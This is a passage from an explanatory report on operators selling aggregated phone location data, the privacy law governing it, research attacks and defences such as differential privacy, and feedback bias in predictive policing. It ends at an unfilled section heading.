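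The profiles were not anonymous. EE told Ruiz that staff could look up one customer's data use to settle a disputed bill, and conceded that "pseudonymous" might be a better word. Article 6 requires operators to erase or anonymise traffic data once they no longer need it to transmit the communication, except for billing or uses the customer has agreed to. On a plain reading, that rules out keeping individual profiles for analytics without consent, and would also rule out much of the phone-by-phone tracking used to tell residents from visitors.

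The ICO disagreed at the time, telling the Open Rights Group that what mattered was whether anyone could be identified in the final product. Its current guidance is stricter on the operators in one respect. Under that guidance, a company that removes names but keeps the means to identify people still holds personal data.

Regulators in Germany and Brazil were stricter. Telefónica announced its Smart Steps product for Britain, Germany and Brazil in 2012. It soon withdrew the German version because of limits on selling location data, although Germany was subject to the same directive as Britain. It promised Brazilian customers an opt-out that it did not give British customers. Telefónica said this was because British law had a concept of anonymous data, which Brazilian authorities did not recognise.

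### Whether operators should have to ask anyway

The Open Rights Group responded to the Sunday Times story by calling for a change in the law. In *EE and sale of user data*, it proposed that companies should need users' permission before offering even anonymised data to others. It also wanted outside experts to review the companies' methods. The group's director, Jim Killock, said the case revealed "a massive loophole in UK data protection law", according to Out-Law News' *Consent should be needed for anonymised data sharing to be lawful*.

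The first argument against asking customers for permission is that reusing their data has benefits. EE gave the examples of forecasting how new roads and railways would affect travel, and of a hypothetical football ground where a surge in map searches shows that visitors are getting lost and need better signs. These uses require data on many people, and each person's data reveals almost nothing about that person.

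Asking customers is also expensive. Vodafone, which did offer an opt-out, planned to contact ten million customers about its analytics and train call-centre staff to answer their questions. It worried that people would tire of such requests. A company that receives only counts of people can't ask them, because it doesn't know who they are.

EE's most technical argument was that letting people opt out would distort the results. An operator that serves 30% of the population would count 60 phones in an area with 200 people. If 10% of its customers in every area opt out, it counts 54 phones, divides by its reduced share of 27% and still gets 200. But if 30% opt out in that area and only 10% overall, it counts 42 phones and estimates 156 people. Ruiz replies that half of Vodafone's customers might still be a large enough sample, but a larger sample doesn't correct this error if opt-out rates differ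 between areas.

EE exaggerated when it said an opt-out would make analytics impossible. An operator knows how many of its customers in each postcode have opted out, and can correct for much of the gap they leave in the data. It already has to correct for people who use other networks. Vodafone let customers opt out by text message and went ahead with its projects. Requiring people to opt in would be a much bigger problem, because most people never change a default setting, and the few who opted in would probably differ from other customers.

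Campaigners relied heavily on a finding that four points in a phone's track are enough to single out 95% of people in a dataset of 1.5 million. The finding is a strong argument against sharing de-identified tracks, and a reason to worry about the profiles EE kept internally. But EE was selling counts of 50, and the finding doesn't show that anyone could identify a person from those.

Their other objections are stronger. Customers can't check whether a company's anonymisation works, and in 2013 no outsider had audited EE's. The benefits may also go to someone other than the customers. The supermarket chain Morrisons used Telefónica's data to decide which postcodes should get its coupons, and said that collecting the same information through loyalty cards would have taken about ten years. Telefónica's customers got nothing in return, unlike shoppers who use loyalty cards.

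People may also reasonably care who uses a count, even if it is anonymous. Someone happy to help plan a railway might not want to help decide which streets the police patrol, especially if they live on one of them. The argument for asking people's permission is therefore weak for transport planning and much stronger for policing, but the law treats an anonymous count the same in both cases.

The ICO once considered a rule that would have partly separated them. A draft of its anonymisation code, quoted by Ruiz, proposed that neither anonymisation nor the use of the results should have a direct detrimental effect on any particular individual, and that there should be a way to take people's objections into account. The final code left out both safeguards. Even the draft might not have covered a forecast that affects a whole street.

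### The United States

American law protects phone records mainly through the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which limits how phone companies use "customer proprietary network information". The definition, as quoted in T-Mobile's petition to the Supreme Court (2026), includes information about the "destination, location, and amount of use" of a phone service that the company has only because the person is its customer. The information doesn't have to include names. Courts have held that the law covers the location data created when phones connect to a network, according to EPIC's *Multiple courts confirm carriers must protect your phone location data*.

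The same law lets phone companies use and disclose aggregate customer information once individual identities and characteristics have been removed. The American and European rules therefore lead to a similar result for data like the London counts. In practice, American customers sometimes had more choice. Ruiz found that American companies marketed their customers' data more aggressively than British ones but had to offer an opt-out, which EE and Telefónica did not.

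The largest American scandal involved the locations of individuals. AT&T, Verizon and other phone companies gave intermediaries access to customers' locations, and the intermediaries sold that access to others. Bode (2026), in *Supreme Court Surprisingly Backs FCC Effort To Punish AT&T, Verizon*, quotes the legal director of the consumer group Public Knowledge, who said that bounty hunters and "even a rogue sheriff" had used it to track people. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, found that the companies had relied on the buyers to obtain customers' consent, which in many cases nobody had done.

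In 2024 the FCC ordered penalties of about $57 million for AT&T and $47 million for Verizon. Both companies paid and then went to court, arguing that the Constitution entitled them to a jury trial before being penalized. One appeals court agreed with AT&T, and another rejected the same argument from Verizon (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders*, 2026).

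On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled eight to one for the FCC. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in the opinion, as quoted by The Record, that "The Commission's factual findings are not conclusive", so the agency could issue the orders without a jury. He also wrote that the orders "did not create an obligation to pay", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Your Location Data Exposed*. If a company refuses to pay, the government has to sue and prove its case in court.

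The ruling therefore preserves the FCC's power to penalise phone companies for misusing location data, but its orders carry less force than they appeared to. The court ruled only on procedure, not on what counts as protected data or valid consent. T-Mobile, which faces a separate $91 million penalty, has asked the court to consider what the definition of protected data covers and how the legal limit on penalties works.

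The American definition and the ePrivacy rules on traffic and location data were written for phone companies' records, not for apps, so they don't cover data from Foursquare, whose check-ins improved the crime forecasts for San Francisco.

### How police obtain one person's records

Police can get a particular person's phone records without buying them. EE explained in a footnote to its statement about Ipsos MORI that the police could request individual customers' data from any operator under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act. Parliament has since replaced those powers with ones in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The ePrivacy Directive allows such access if national law authorises it. EE kept the records it retained for law enforcement in separate databases.

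Each of these requests needs legal authority, but a detective can use them to find out whom a suspect called, when, and from where. Detectives can't get this information from counts of 50 or more people, and TechWeekEurope suggested that this may have put the Metropolitan Police off the Ipsos MORI data.

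## Experiments that recover individuals from aggregated location counts

The neighbour who worked out that Ruth Hale was at home needed two tables that differed by one person. Since 2017, researchers have tested attacks that can work on a single long series of ordinary counts. Trajectory recovery attacks rebuild the path of each phone, while membership inference attacks test whether a particular person is among those counted. Both rely on people's movements being regular and distinctive.

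### How regular and distinctive people's movements are

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, measured how regular and how distinctive people's movements were in a Chinese city with more than 8,000 towers. They had a week of records for 100,000 subscribers of a phone operator and two weeks for 15,500 users of a mobile app. The operator's subscribers produced 36% of their records at the tower they used most and 83% at their top five. Between midnight and 6 a.m., 62% of these subscribers used only one tower. Yet a subscriber's top three towers distinguished 67% of them from everyone else, and the top five distinguished more than 95%.

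People move in regular patterns, so an attacker can predict where a phone will be next. These patterns also differ enough between people that the attacker can recognise the same person on another day and eventually link the track to a name.

### Rebuilding tracks from counts

Xu and colleagues' attack starts with the number of phones at each tower in each half hour. The attacker has no names and no sample tracks, and has to work out which phone in one half hour is which in the next. Mathematicians call this an assignment problem. Here is a tiny version with three phones and three towers along one straight road:

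| Tower | Phones at 02:00 | Phones at 02:30 |
|---|---|---|
| Elm Road | 2 | 1 |
| Station, 1 km from Elm Road | 0 | 1 |
| Hospital, 4 km from Elm Road | 1 | 1 |

Call the two phones that start at Elm Road A and B, and the one at the hospital C. The attacker gives every possible move a cost, which at night is simply the distance in kilometres:

| | To Elm Road | To station | To hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
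| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 0 |

There are six ways to match the phones to the 02:30 locations. The shortest total distance is 1 km, with C staying at the hospital and one Elm Road phone moving to the station. If C had gone to the station instead, an Elm Road phone would have had to replace it at the hospital, for a total of 7 km. The attacker therefore concludes that C stayed at the hospital. The attacker can't tell from the counts whether A or B went to the station and has to guess, and a wrong guess can make the rest of both tracks wrong.

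In general, the attacker minimises

Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

where cᵢⱼ is the cost of linking track i to location j, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if the attacker makes that link and 0 if not. Each track gets exactly one location, and each location goes to exactly one track. A standard method, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the cheapest matching for n phones in roughly n³ steps.

People move around more during the day, so the attacker assumes that each phone will keep the same speed and direction. If a phone moved 1 km east in the last half hour, the attacker expects it to move another 1 km east in the next, and penalises each possible location by its distance from that point.

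The last step is to join the tracks from different days. Its cost uses Shannon entropy, calculated from the share of a track's time at each tower:

G = H(both days combined) − ½ [H(day 1) + H(day 2)]

If the tracks from both days are split equally between Elm Road and the hospital, all three entropies are 1 bit and G is 0, which suggests that the tracks belong to the same person. If the second day's track is instead split equally between two other towers, the combined entropy is 2 bits and G is 1.

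The attack recovered 91% of the points in the app users' tracks and 73% of those in the operator's data. The recovered tracks have no names, but more than 95% of them had a unique pair of most-used locations, so someone who knew where Ruth lived and worked could probably find her track.

Accuracy fell as the number of phones grew, from about 99% with 1,000 phones to about 50% with all 100,000, so the 73% figure apparently comes from a smaller sample of the operator's data. High accuracy is also easier to reach when people hardly move. The app's users produced 76% of their records at one tower, so an attacker who guessed that each of them never left it might get about three-quarters of the points right.

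The way Xu and colleagues prepared the data may also have helped the attack. The operator's subscribers averaged 261 records in a week of 336 half hours. To fill the gaps, the researchers assumed that a phone moved steadily in a straight line between records, and the attack makes nearly the same assumption about daytime movement.

When Xu and colleagues made the counts coarser by replacing towers with districts of about 100 towers each, accuracy rose from 73% to 89%, because people change district less often than they change tower. But districts reveal less about a person than towers do, and the share of tracks that could be singled out by their top two locations fell from 95% to 62%.

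Neither dataset was public, so D'Silva, Shahi and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, rebuilt the attack from its description and tested it on public GPS tracks of up to 43 people in Beijing and 197 taxis in Porto. The original method got at most 41% of the points right. An improved version, which learns the moves people commonly make, reached 54% for a group of 37 people and 32% for the taxis. They concluded that counts leak individual tracks, but that the figures first reported probably overstated how well the attack would work in practice.

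That seems right, especially since small groups should have been easier. But their test wasn't a clean comparison either, because they had to shift the Beijing tracks to a common starting date to get enough people into one period, and taxi drivers don't move like ordinary phone users. Neither study gives a reliable estimate of accuracy for a typical phone network.

### Testing whether someone is in the counts

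In membership inference, the attacker already knows something about the target's movements and only wants to find out whether the target's data went into a table. *Sub-optimal Learning in Meta-Classifier Attacks* (2024) describes a simple version, which adds up the published counts for the places and times that the target visited and guesses that the target is included if the total is above a threshold. Including a target who made 100 such visits raises the total by 100.

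Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro (2017), in *Knock Knock, Who's There?*, used machine learning for the same purpose. They made practice tables with and without the target, and trained a classifier to tell them apart. Their main data came from London: hourly records of the 10,000 most active Oyster travel cards at 582 stations in March 2010. The results, given here as average AUC, depended heavily on what the attacker knew:

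| The attacker's knowledge | Group of 100 | Group of 1,000 | Group of 9,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The movements of 1,100 cardholders, including the target | 0.83 | Close to 0.5 | Not tested |
| Past counts for the same groups, and which ones included the target | Over 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Past counts for different groups, and which ones included the target | 0.78 | Close to 0.5 | Slightly above 0.5 |

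The result in the middle row is alarming, but few attackers would ever have the information it requires. It does show that the attack works better on people with regular habits. In groups of 1,000, the attack scored 0.97 on a Monday and 0.80 on a Saturday. On San Francisco taxis, which have no commute, it averaged only 0.57 in groups of 500.

In a follow-up, *Measuring Membership Privacy on Aggregate Location Time-Series*, Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro (2020) improved on the near-0.5 results for large groups by finding a better way to condense the counts before training the classifier. For groups of 1,000, with knowledge of 1,100 cardholders, this raised the average AUC by 65%. People who used many different stations or travelled at quiet times were the easiest to detect, while rush-hour commuters were harder.

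A rival phone company is more likely than a neighbour to have the movements of 1,100 people. *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data* (Guan, Cretu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that doesn't need such records. The attacker starts with the published counts and some of the target's visits. The counts show how busy each place is at each hour, and roughly how many visits an average person makes. The attacker uses this to invent thousands of plausible people, then builds practice tables from them to train a classifier. Each pair of tables is identical except that one includes the target and the other includes someone else, which helps the classifier ignore everyone but the target.

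Guan and colleagues tested the attack on call records from about 11,000 people in a Latin American city, with hourly counts at about 500 towers during June 2021. For groups of 1,000 people, the AUC for detecting whether someone was in the group was 0.99 on the raw counts. Zero counts made part of this easy. Someone who used a tower at an hour when its published count is zero can't be in the group, and 1,000 people spread over 500 towers leave many zeros.

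More worryingly, the attack still reached an AUC of 0.84 when the attacker knew only a tenth of the target's visits and the researchers had added noise to protect single visits and deleted counts of one. For a heavy phone user, a tenth can be dozens of visits. For one target with only nine visits, of which the attacker knew one, the AUC was 0.66, which is better than guessing but far from proof.

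The attacker also needs to know when the target visited each place. When Guan and colleagues gave the attacker only the places targets had visited, the AUC on the call records was no higher than 0.53. Ruth's neighbour would need to know when her phone was active at Elm Road or the hospital. A partner or close colleague might know that, so the ICO's "motivated intruder" might be able to carry out this attack.

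The attacker's gain depends on whom the table covers. Being in a count of all an operator's customers reveals little beyond a person's choice of network. Pyrgelis and colleagues give the example of a table of Alzheimer's patients' movements, where being in the count reveals a diagnosis.

### Deleting small counts and adding noise

Small-count suppression can be written as a formula. If A(s,t) is the true count at place s in hour t, and k is the threshold, the published count is

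A′(s,t) = A(s,t) if A(s,t) > k, and 0 otherwise.

In Guan and colleagues' test, a threshold of five reduced the AUC to below 0.55, but only by removing 99% of the non-zero counts. With more people, the counts are larger, so a threshold removes fewer of them. In their follow-up study, Pyrgelis and colleagues found that thresholds below 10 gave no protection in groups of 9,500 Oyster users against an attacker who knew past counts for the same groups. A threshold of 40 removed 75% of the attacker's advantage over guessing. So judging how safe a release is requires knowing how much of the data a threshold such as Telefónica's ten removes, as well as the threshold itself.

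Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from a release, whatever they already know. Take two datasets, D₁ and D₂, that differ in one record. A randomised method M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

Under differential privacy, including one more record can't make any result much more or less likely. The privacy budget, ε, limits how much the likelihood can change, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. *Differentially Private Modeling of Disease Transmission within Human Contact Networks* (2026) lists the 2020 US census and Google's Covid-19 mobility reports among the method's real-world uses.

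The usual method is to add random noise from the Laplace distribution, which makes small errors likely and large ones rare. The average size of the error is Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one record can change the counts in total.

The count at Elm Road is 12 phones, or 11 without Ruth's. One visit changes one count by 1, so Δ is 1. With ε = 1, the average error is also 1. If the computer draws +1.4, the noisy count is 13.4, and the operator publishes it rounded down to 13.

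The neighbour knows that the other 11 phones were there and wants to know if Ruth's was too. The operator had an 11.6% chance of publishing 13 if the true count was 12, and a 4.3% chance if it was 11. Publishing 13 was therefore about 2.7 times as likely if Ruth's phone was there, and this ratio, e¹, is the largest that ε = 1 allows. If the neighbour first thought there was a 50% chance that Ruth was at home, that rises to 73%, and no other published figure could have raised it further. With ε = 0.1, the limit would be 52.5%, but the average error would be 10, which is too large for a count of 12 and tolerable for a count of 340.

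This limit applies to one record, and the operator has to decide whether a record means a visit, a day or a whole person. This choice is called the privacy unit. Suppose that Ruth's phone appears in at most 20 counts a day, or 140 in a week, and the operator publishes one week of counts:

| What the operator protects | Δ | Average error in each count at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One visit | 1 | 1 |
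| One day | 20 | 20 |
| One person, for the whole week | 140 | 140 |

An operator could truthfully describe all three as differential privacy with ε = 1. But if the guarantee protects only single visits, an attacker can combine evidence from many counts. Over a day of 20 counts, the maximum factor by which the odds can change rises from e to e²⁰, or about 485 million, which is too high to offer any real protection.

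If Ruth made 100 visits, she adds 100 to the total in the attack that adds up counts. The noise in those 100 counts partly cancels out, leaving a standard deviation of about 14 if the operator protects single visits and 283 if it protects whole days. Ruth's visits are therefore easy to detect in the first case but hidden by the noise in the second, leaving aside ordinary variation in how many other people are around.

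In Guan and colleagues' results, the same ε gave different protection depending on whether the noise protected visits or days. Protecting visits at ε = 1 left the attack's AUC above 0.9 on the call records. Protecting days at ε = 1, with each person limited to 20 visits a day, brought it below 0.55. At ε = 10, protecting days added an average error of only 2 to the counts, and the attack worked again. They report that Apple has used ε values between 2 and 16 per user per day for data from its phones. *Context-Aware Metric Differential Privacy for Vehicle Trajectory Data* (2026) similarly warns that methods for protecting vehicle tracks may be protecting different things even when they have the same ε.

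### What protection costs in accuracy

Pyrgelis and colleagues measured the cost in their 2017 study, using a week of counts for 9,500 Oyster users. The table shows the average error as a multiple of the true count, with an adjustment for very small counts:

| Method | Error at ε = 1 | Error at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Protects single visits | 0.3 | 0.002 |
| Protects the person's whole week, with plain Laplace noise | 81.7 | 8.2 |
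| Protects the person's whole week, with noise designed for time series | 0.7 | 0.03 |

Plain noise strong enough to protect a person's whole week of data made the counts useless. The method in the last row, which summarises each station's pattern over the week in a few numbers and adds noise to those, did far better, but its error of 70% is still large. At ε = 10, its counts were accurate to about 3%, but it gave little protection, since an attacker who had trained on similarly noisy tables lost only about 20% of their advantage over guessing.

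The 2026 vehicle study tested several methods for disguising locations and found the same trade-off, in which keeping locations more accurate required weakening the protection.

Average error can overstate how much protection reduces the usefulness of counts to someone who only needs to know which places are busy. In the follow-up, Pyrgelis and colleagues tried to identify the busiest 10% of stations in each hour from protected counts. They tested publishing ranges, such as 120–130 instead of 124, and randomly dropping some of each person's records before counting. Both methods lowered the F1 score by only about 0.1 to 0.15 and removed between 50% and 80% of the attacker's advantage. That is a good trade-off for someone planning station staff. None of these experiments tested the effect on a crime forecast, but the London forecast would probably have lost more accuracy, because it relied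 on finer details, such as how the share of people at home in a small cell varied between days.

### What the attacks imply for the London data

The trajectory recovery attack, as Xu and colleagues designed it, wouldn't work on the London footfall counts that Bogomolov and colleagues used. D'Silva and colleagues explain that the attack needs complete counts of a fixed set of people, so that the total is the same at every time step. The London counts were based only on the phones that made calls in each hour, so the set of people kept changing.

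The scaled-up totals also include people who have no track to recover. An attacker could try to undo the scaling and allow for phones that disappear and return, but this would add a lot of guesswork, and neither research team tested it. The number of phones is another obstacle. If Telefónica had served a quarter of London's eight million people, an attacker would have had to match two million phones, 20 times as many as in Xu and colleagues' largest test, which would take about 8,000 times as much computation at every step.

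Membership inference is harder to rule out because it doesn't need complete counts. Guan and colleagues' attack worked on ordinary call records, which have gaps. Larger groups made the attack less accurate, but the decline was slow. The AUC on raw counts fell from 0.999 for 1,000 people to 0.977 for 3,000. Nobody can safely extend that trend to all of a phone company's customers. The many small counts in the London data would help an attacker, but the two weeks over Christmas and New Year would probably make the attack harder, since regular commuting makes many people easy to detect.

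Scaling up the counts could also have weakened Telefónica's minimum group size. With a 30% market share, an estimate of ten people is based on three phones. If Telefónica applied its minimum after scaling, some published figures could have come from only three customers. *Protecting participants or population?* (2025), which studies tables of journeys, measures privacy separately for the people in the data and the larger population they represent.

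These experiments undermine the argument that the data raised few or no privacy concerns simply because they were aggregated, though none shows that the datathon contestants could have recovered a Londoner's movements. Researchers published these attacks only after the datathon, so the contestants can't be blamed for not trying them. An operator can try them now and, because it has the real tracks, check how many of its customers an attacker would find. Pyrgelis and colleagues suggest that companies do this before releasing any counts, and that regulators use the same test to look for violations.

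## Police use of crime maps and the people who live in flagged areas

Even if an operator fixed every weakness described so far, and nobody could learn anything about Ruth Hale from its counts, the police could still use a forecast based on those counts to send more patrols to Elm Road, where she lives. Whether that helps or harms her depends on what officers do there, and on whether the records behind the forecast reflect where crime happens or only where the police have looked for it.

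### How patrols change the records

Crime models learn only from recorded crime. According to official figures quoted in The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), only 41% of victims of violent crime in the United States told the police. Police records also include crimes that officers discover themselves, which depend on where the officers go.

Imagine that Elm Road and nearby Mill Lane each have 100 crimes a month, of which residents report 40. The police have ten patrols, and each patrol discovers two further crimes a month. For historical reasons, six patrols work around Elm Road and four around Mill Lane, so the police record 52 crimes at Elm Road and 48 at Mill Lane. The table shows how many patrols Elm Road gets in later months if the police follow the previous month's records:

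| Records used | How the police assign patrols | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered crimes only | In proportion to the records | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| All recorded crimes | In proportion to the records | 6 | 5.2 | 5.04 |
| All recorded crimes | All ten to the area with more | 6 | 10 | 10 |

In the first row, the patrols discover 12 crimes at Elm Road and 8 at Mill Lane, which seems to justify the original split, so the police never find out that the areas are equal. In the second, residents' reports gradually correct the mistake. In the third, the police treat the map as a list of hotspots and send everyone to the top one. From then on they record 60 crimes a month at Elm Road and 40 at Mill Lane, and anyone who checked the forecast against these records would conclude it was right.

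A feedback loop is not inevitable, but it is most likely when officers discover much of the recorded crime themselves or when police concentrate heavily on the highest-ranked areas.

### The Oakland simulation

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared police records of drug arrests in Oakland, California, in 2010 with an estimate of where drug users lived. They made the estimate by applying a national health survey to a simulated population with the same demographics as Oakland's. The arrests clustered in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many arrests as areas outside the clusters. Estimated drug use was spread much more evenly.

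Lum and Isaac then took an algorithm adapted from earthquake prediction and published by PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to American police forces, and ran it on the drug crime records for each day of 2011. Black residents would have had police sent to their areas at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups. To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that crime was concentrated in the places it had already flagged.

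The 20% figure was an assumption, and The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not use predictions made for a police force. The estimate also placed drug crimes where users live, which may not be where they buy or take drugs. HRDAG, Lum and Isaac's research group, replied in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It added that the feedback loop would occur even if the first records were representative.

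The simulation is a strong reason not to forecast drug crime from police records. It is less informative about burglary, because the police usually learn about burglaries from the victims.

### Why the loop can run away

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with an urn that holds a red ball for each recorded crime in area A and a black ball for each one in area B. Each day the police draw a ball, send their only officer to the matching area and put the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the police add another ball of that colour.

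When both areas have the same crime rate, the final share of red balls is random, with odds that depend only on the starting numbers. An urn that starts with six red balls and four black ones will end up 60% red on average, but it could settle well above or below that. When the rates differ even slightly, nearly all the patrols eventually go to the area with more crime. This happens even if an officer has a 10% chance of discovering a crime on each visit to A and an 11% chance in B, which means B has only 52% of the crime.

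This second result can take a very long time to appear, which makes it less alarming than it sounds. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, it would take about 30,000 recorded crimes for the difference in rates alone to give B twice as many balls as A. The process is faster when the crime rates are further apart or the system stops using old records, as PredPol's did. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn for 1,000 simulated days with Oakland data, giving each ball a 1% chance of being deleted each day. They compared the two areas with the most recorded incidents. The first should have received 56.7% of the patrols but ended up with all of them. When they also counted residents' reports, the split was closer to the correct one but still not right.

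As a remedy, they also propose discarding discovered crimes in proportion to how often the police visit each area. If officers spend 90% of their days in area A and 10% in area B, and the areas have equal crime, they will discover nine times as many crimes in A. Discarding 90% of A's discoveries and 10% of B's leaves the same number from each. This corrected the forecasts in simulations, including some with PredPol's algorithm, though the PredPol forecasts remained noisy.

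The remedy requires knowing which crimes officers discovered. The crime reports that The Markup obtained from Plainfield, New Jersey, did not include this information. The remedy also relies on residents in different areas being equally likely to report crime, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that it might fail if they aren't.

### What happened when police used the forecasts

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examines arrests during a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol. Each day, officers received a map of 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. Either an algorithm or a police analyst, selected at random, had chosen the boxes, and the officers didn't know which.

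The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the boxes and the other days, and total arrests in the divisions did not rise. But there were about twice as many arrests inside the boxes on the algorithm's days, which Brantingham and colleagues attribute to the algorithm choosing places with more crime. Arrests per recorded crime were similar in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third.

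The trial is useful evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts. It can't show whether the software was fair, because the analysts' maps may also have been biased and the trial had no group without targeted patrols. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report, so any feedback would have been weak. Brantingham and colleagues warn that the result might not hold for forecasts based on arrests or on crimes that police have more discretion over.

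Arrests are a small part of residents' experience of the police. The Los Angeles police have about 1.5 million contacts with the public each year, and only about 24,000 end in arrest. Brantingham and colleagues think it unlikely that stops and searches rose while arrests did not, but they had no data on stops and searches.

The main argument for crime maps is that patrolling hotspots can work. According to the experiments that Brantingham and colleagues summarise, police presence alone deters crime, the effect lasts for a while after officers leave, and nearby streets seem to benefit too. If so, a map could make a street safer without police stopping anyone.

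It is less clear that forecasting software adds much to this. In the Los Angeles trial, at average patrol times, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts', but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* reports that a randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime. Crime fell by 8% and 9% in two Atlanta zones that tried PredPol, but this was not a randomised trial, so something else may have been the cause. In a Philadelphia trial, patrols by marked cars reduced property crime in the predicted areas, though probably not by enough to affect the citywide total.

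The accuracy of deployed software is also hard to measure, because a patrol might prevent the crime that the software predicted. Plainfield offered a way around this problem. Its police bought forecasts from PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, but told The Markup that they rarely if ever used them to direct patrols. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that fewer than 100 of 23,631 predictions matched a crime of the right type at the right place and time. The results for the two main categories were:

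| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes reported | 139 | 116 |
| Crimes predicted | 20 | 8 |
| Share of predictions that were right | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The software's predictions of robbery and assault were right roughly ten times as often as random guesses would have been, so The Markup's description, slightly better than throwing darts at a map, is too harsh for those crimes. About six predictions in 1,000 were right. In Plainfield, which covers about six square miles, a randomly chosen box of the size used in the audit would have contained one of those crimes in about one 12-hour shift in 2,000. A comparison with a map of last year's hotspots would be fairer, but the audit doesn't include one.

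If officers had followed the predictions, more than 99% of their visits would have been to places where nobody reported the predicted crime during that shift. In an earlier investigation of 38 police departments and other agencies, The Markup found the software disproportionately sent officers to neighbourhoods with more low-income, Black and Latino residents.

### Whether phone data breaks the loop

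A model that predicts crime from phone data still depends on police records, because it uses them to learn which patterns of phone activity go with high crime. This is true even though the police don't create the phone data, and extra patrols on Elm Road won't much change how many phones are there at 22:00.

Suppose the police have recorded 60 crimes a month at Elm Road and 40 at Mill Lane, though the true numbers are equal. If the two areas have identical phone activity, a model that uses nothing else has to give them the same forecast, which would help to correct the bias. But suppose more people are at home during the day on Elm Road because many of them work nights or have no job. The model may learn that this pattern goes with high crime and flag other streets that share it, including ones the police have rarely patrolled. Phone data would then spread the bias to new places. This is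 a concern for the London model because most of its best features measured the percentage of people at home.

Many later models, including the neural network that Albors Zumel and colleagues tested in four American cities, also use past crime data, so the records that patrols produce still feed directly into the next forecast.

*Fair Urban Crime Prediction with Human Mobility Big Data* (Wu, 2021) tested the fairness of models that predict which census tracts in Baltimore, Minneapolis, Austin and Chicago will have a crime the next day. It compared predictions from past crime alone with predictions that also used data on people's movements between tracts. One measure of fairness was each racial or ethnic group's false positive rate, which is the share of its members in tracts without recorded crime whose tract the model flagged anyway. With mobility data included, the rate for property crime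 in Chicago was 62% higher for Black residents than for white residents. In Minneapolis, the difference was 4%.

Mobility data made the best model 2% to 7% more accurate, depending on the city and type of crime. The effect of the data on fairness varied more. They made forecasts less fair on nearly every measure in Baltimore and on most in Minneapolis, but improved 13 of the 24 measures in Chicago and 10 in Austin. The ratio of Black to white residents in flagged tracts rose by 5.8% for property crime in Baltimore and fell by 14.7% for violent crime in Chicago. A police force therefore can't assume that phone data will make its forecasts fairer, or rely on an audit from another city.

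Wu also tried to correct for unreported crime. The corrected model uses poverty, unemployment and other local statistics to estimate the share of crimes reported in each tract, then forecasts the total number of crimes. It was generally fairer, but it lost about as much accuracy as the mobility data had added. *Addressing Under-Reporting to Enhance Fairness and Accuracy in Mobility-based Crime Prediction* (Wu, Frias-Martinez and Frias-Martinez, 2020) describes a related model for longer-term forecasts that improved both accuracy and fairness.

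Part of the measured loss in accuracy may not be real. Wu could score forecasts only against recorded crime, so a correct prediction of an unreported burglary would count as an error. The fairness scores have the same weakness, since some apparent false alarms may be places where crimes happened but nobody reported them.

Researchers can also use forecasts to scrutinise the police. *Event-level prediction of urban crime reveals a signature of enforcement bias* presents a model that predicts crime from past reports, and uses the results to look for bias in how American cities enforce the law.

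### Why consent doesn't prevent group harm

Ruth could ask her operator to leave her phone out of its counts. If it agreed, the figure for her area would fall from 340 to 339, and the forecast and the patrols would almost certainly stay the same. Differential privacy comes close to guaranteeing this because it ensures that one person's data can barely change a result. Withdrawing the data therefore does little to protect that person from the result's consequences.

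Group harm doesn't depend on who contributed data, so a neighbour without a phone gets the same patrols as Ruth. Many of the phones counted near Elm Road belong to people who work there or are passing through, and the model learned partly from data on other districts. If all those people had agreed to the use of their data, they would have agreed to something that mostly affects the residents.

Lum and Isaac note that researchers have linked heavy police surveillance to worse mental and physical health, and that every contact with police is another opportunity for violence. Legal scholars also worry that officers who know they are in a predicted hotspot will be quicker to suspect the people they see there.

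Residents of hotspots are likely victims of crime there, so they have the most to gain from patrols that work. Residents of wrongly flagged areas, such as the three in ten flagged London cells that had little crime, face the harms of extra patrols with less of the benefit. Police forces have always decided where to patrol without asking each resident, and would find it hard to work any other way. So group harm is a poor argument for giving every phone user a veto, but a better one for controlling how the police use forecasts. For example, a council could require its police force to show that a forecast predicts crime better than a simple map of past crime, and to publish the number of stops in flagged areas as well as arrests.

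### The rules in the European Union and Britain

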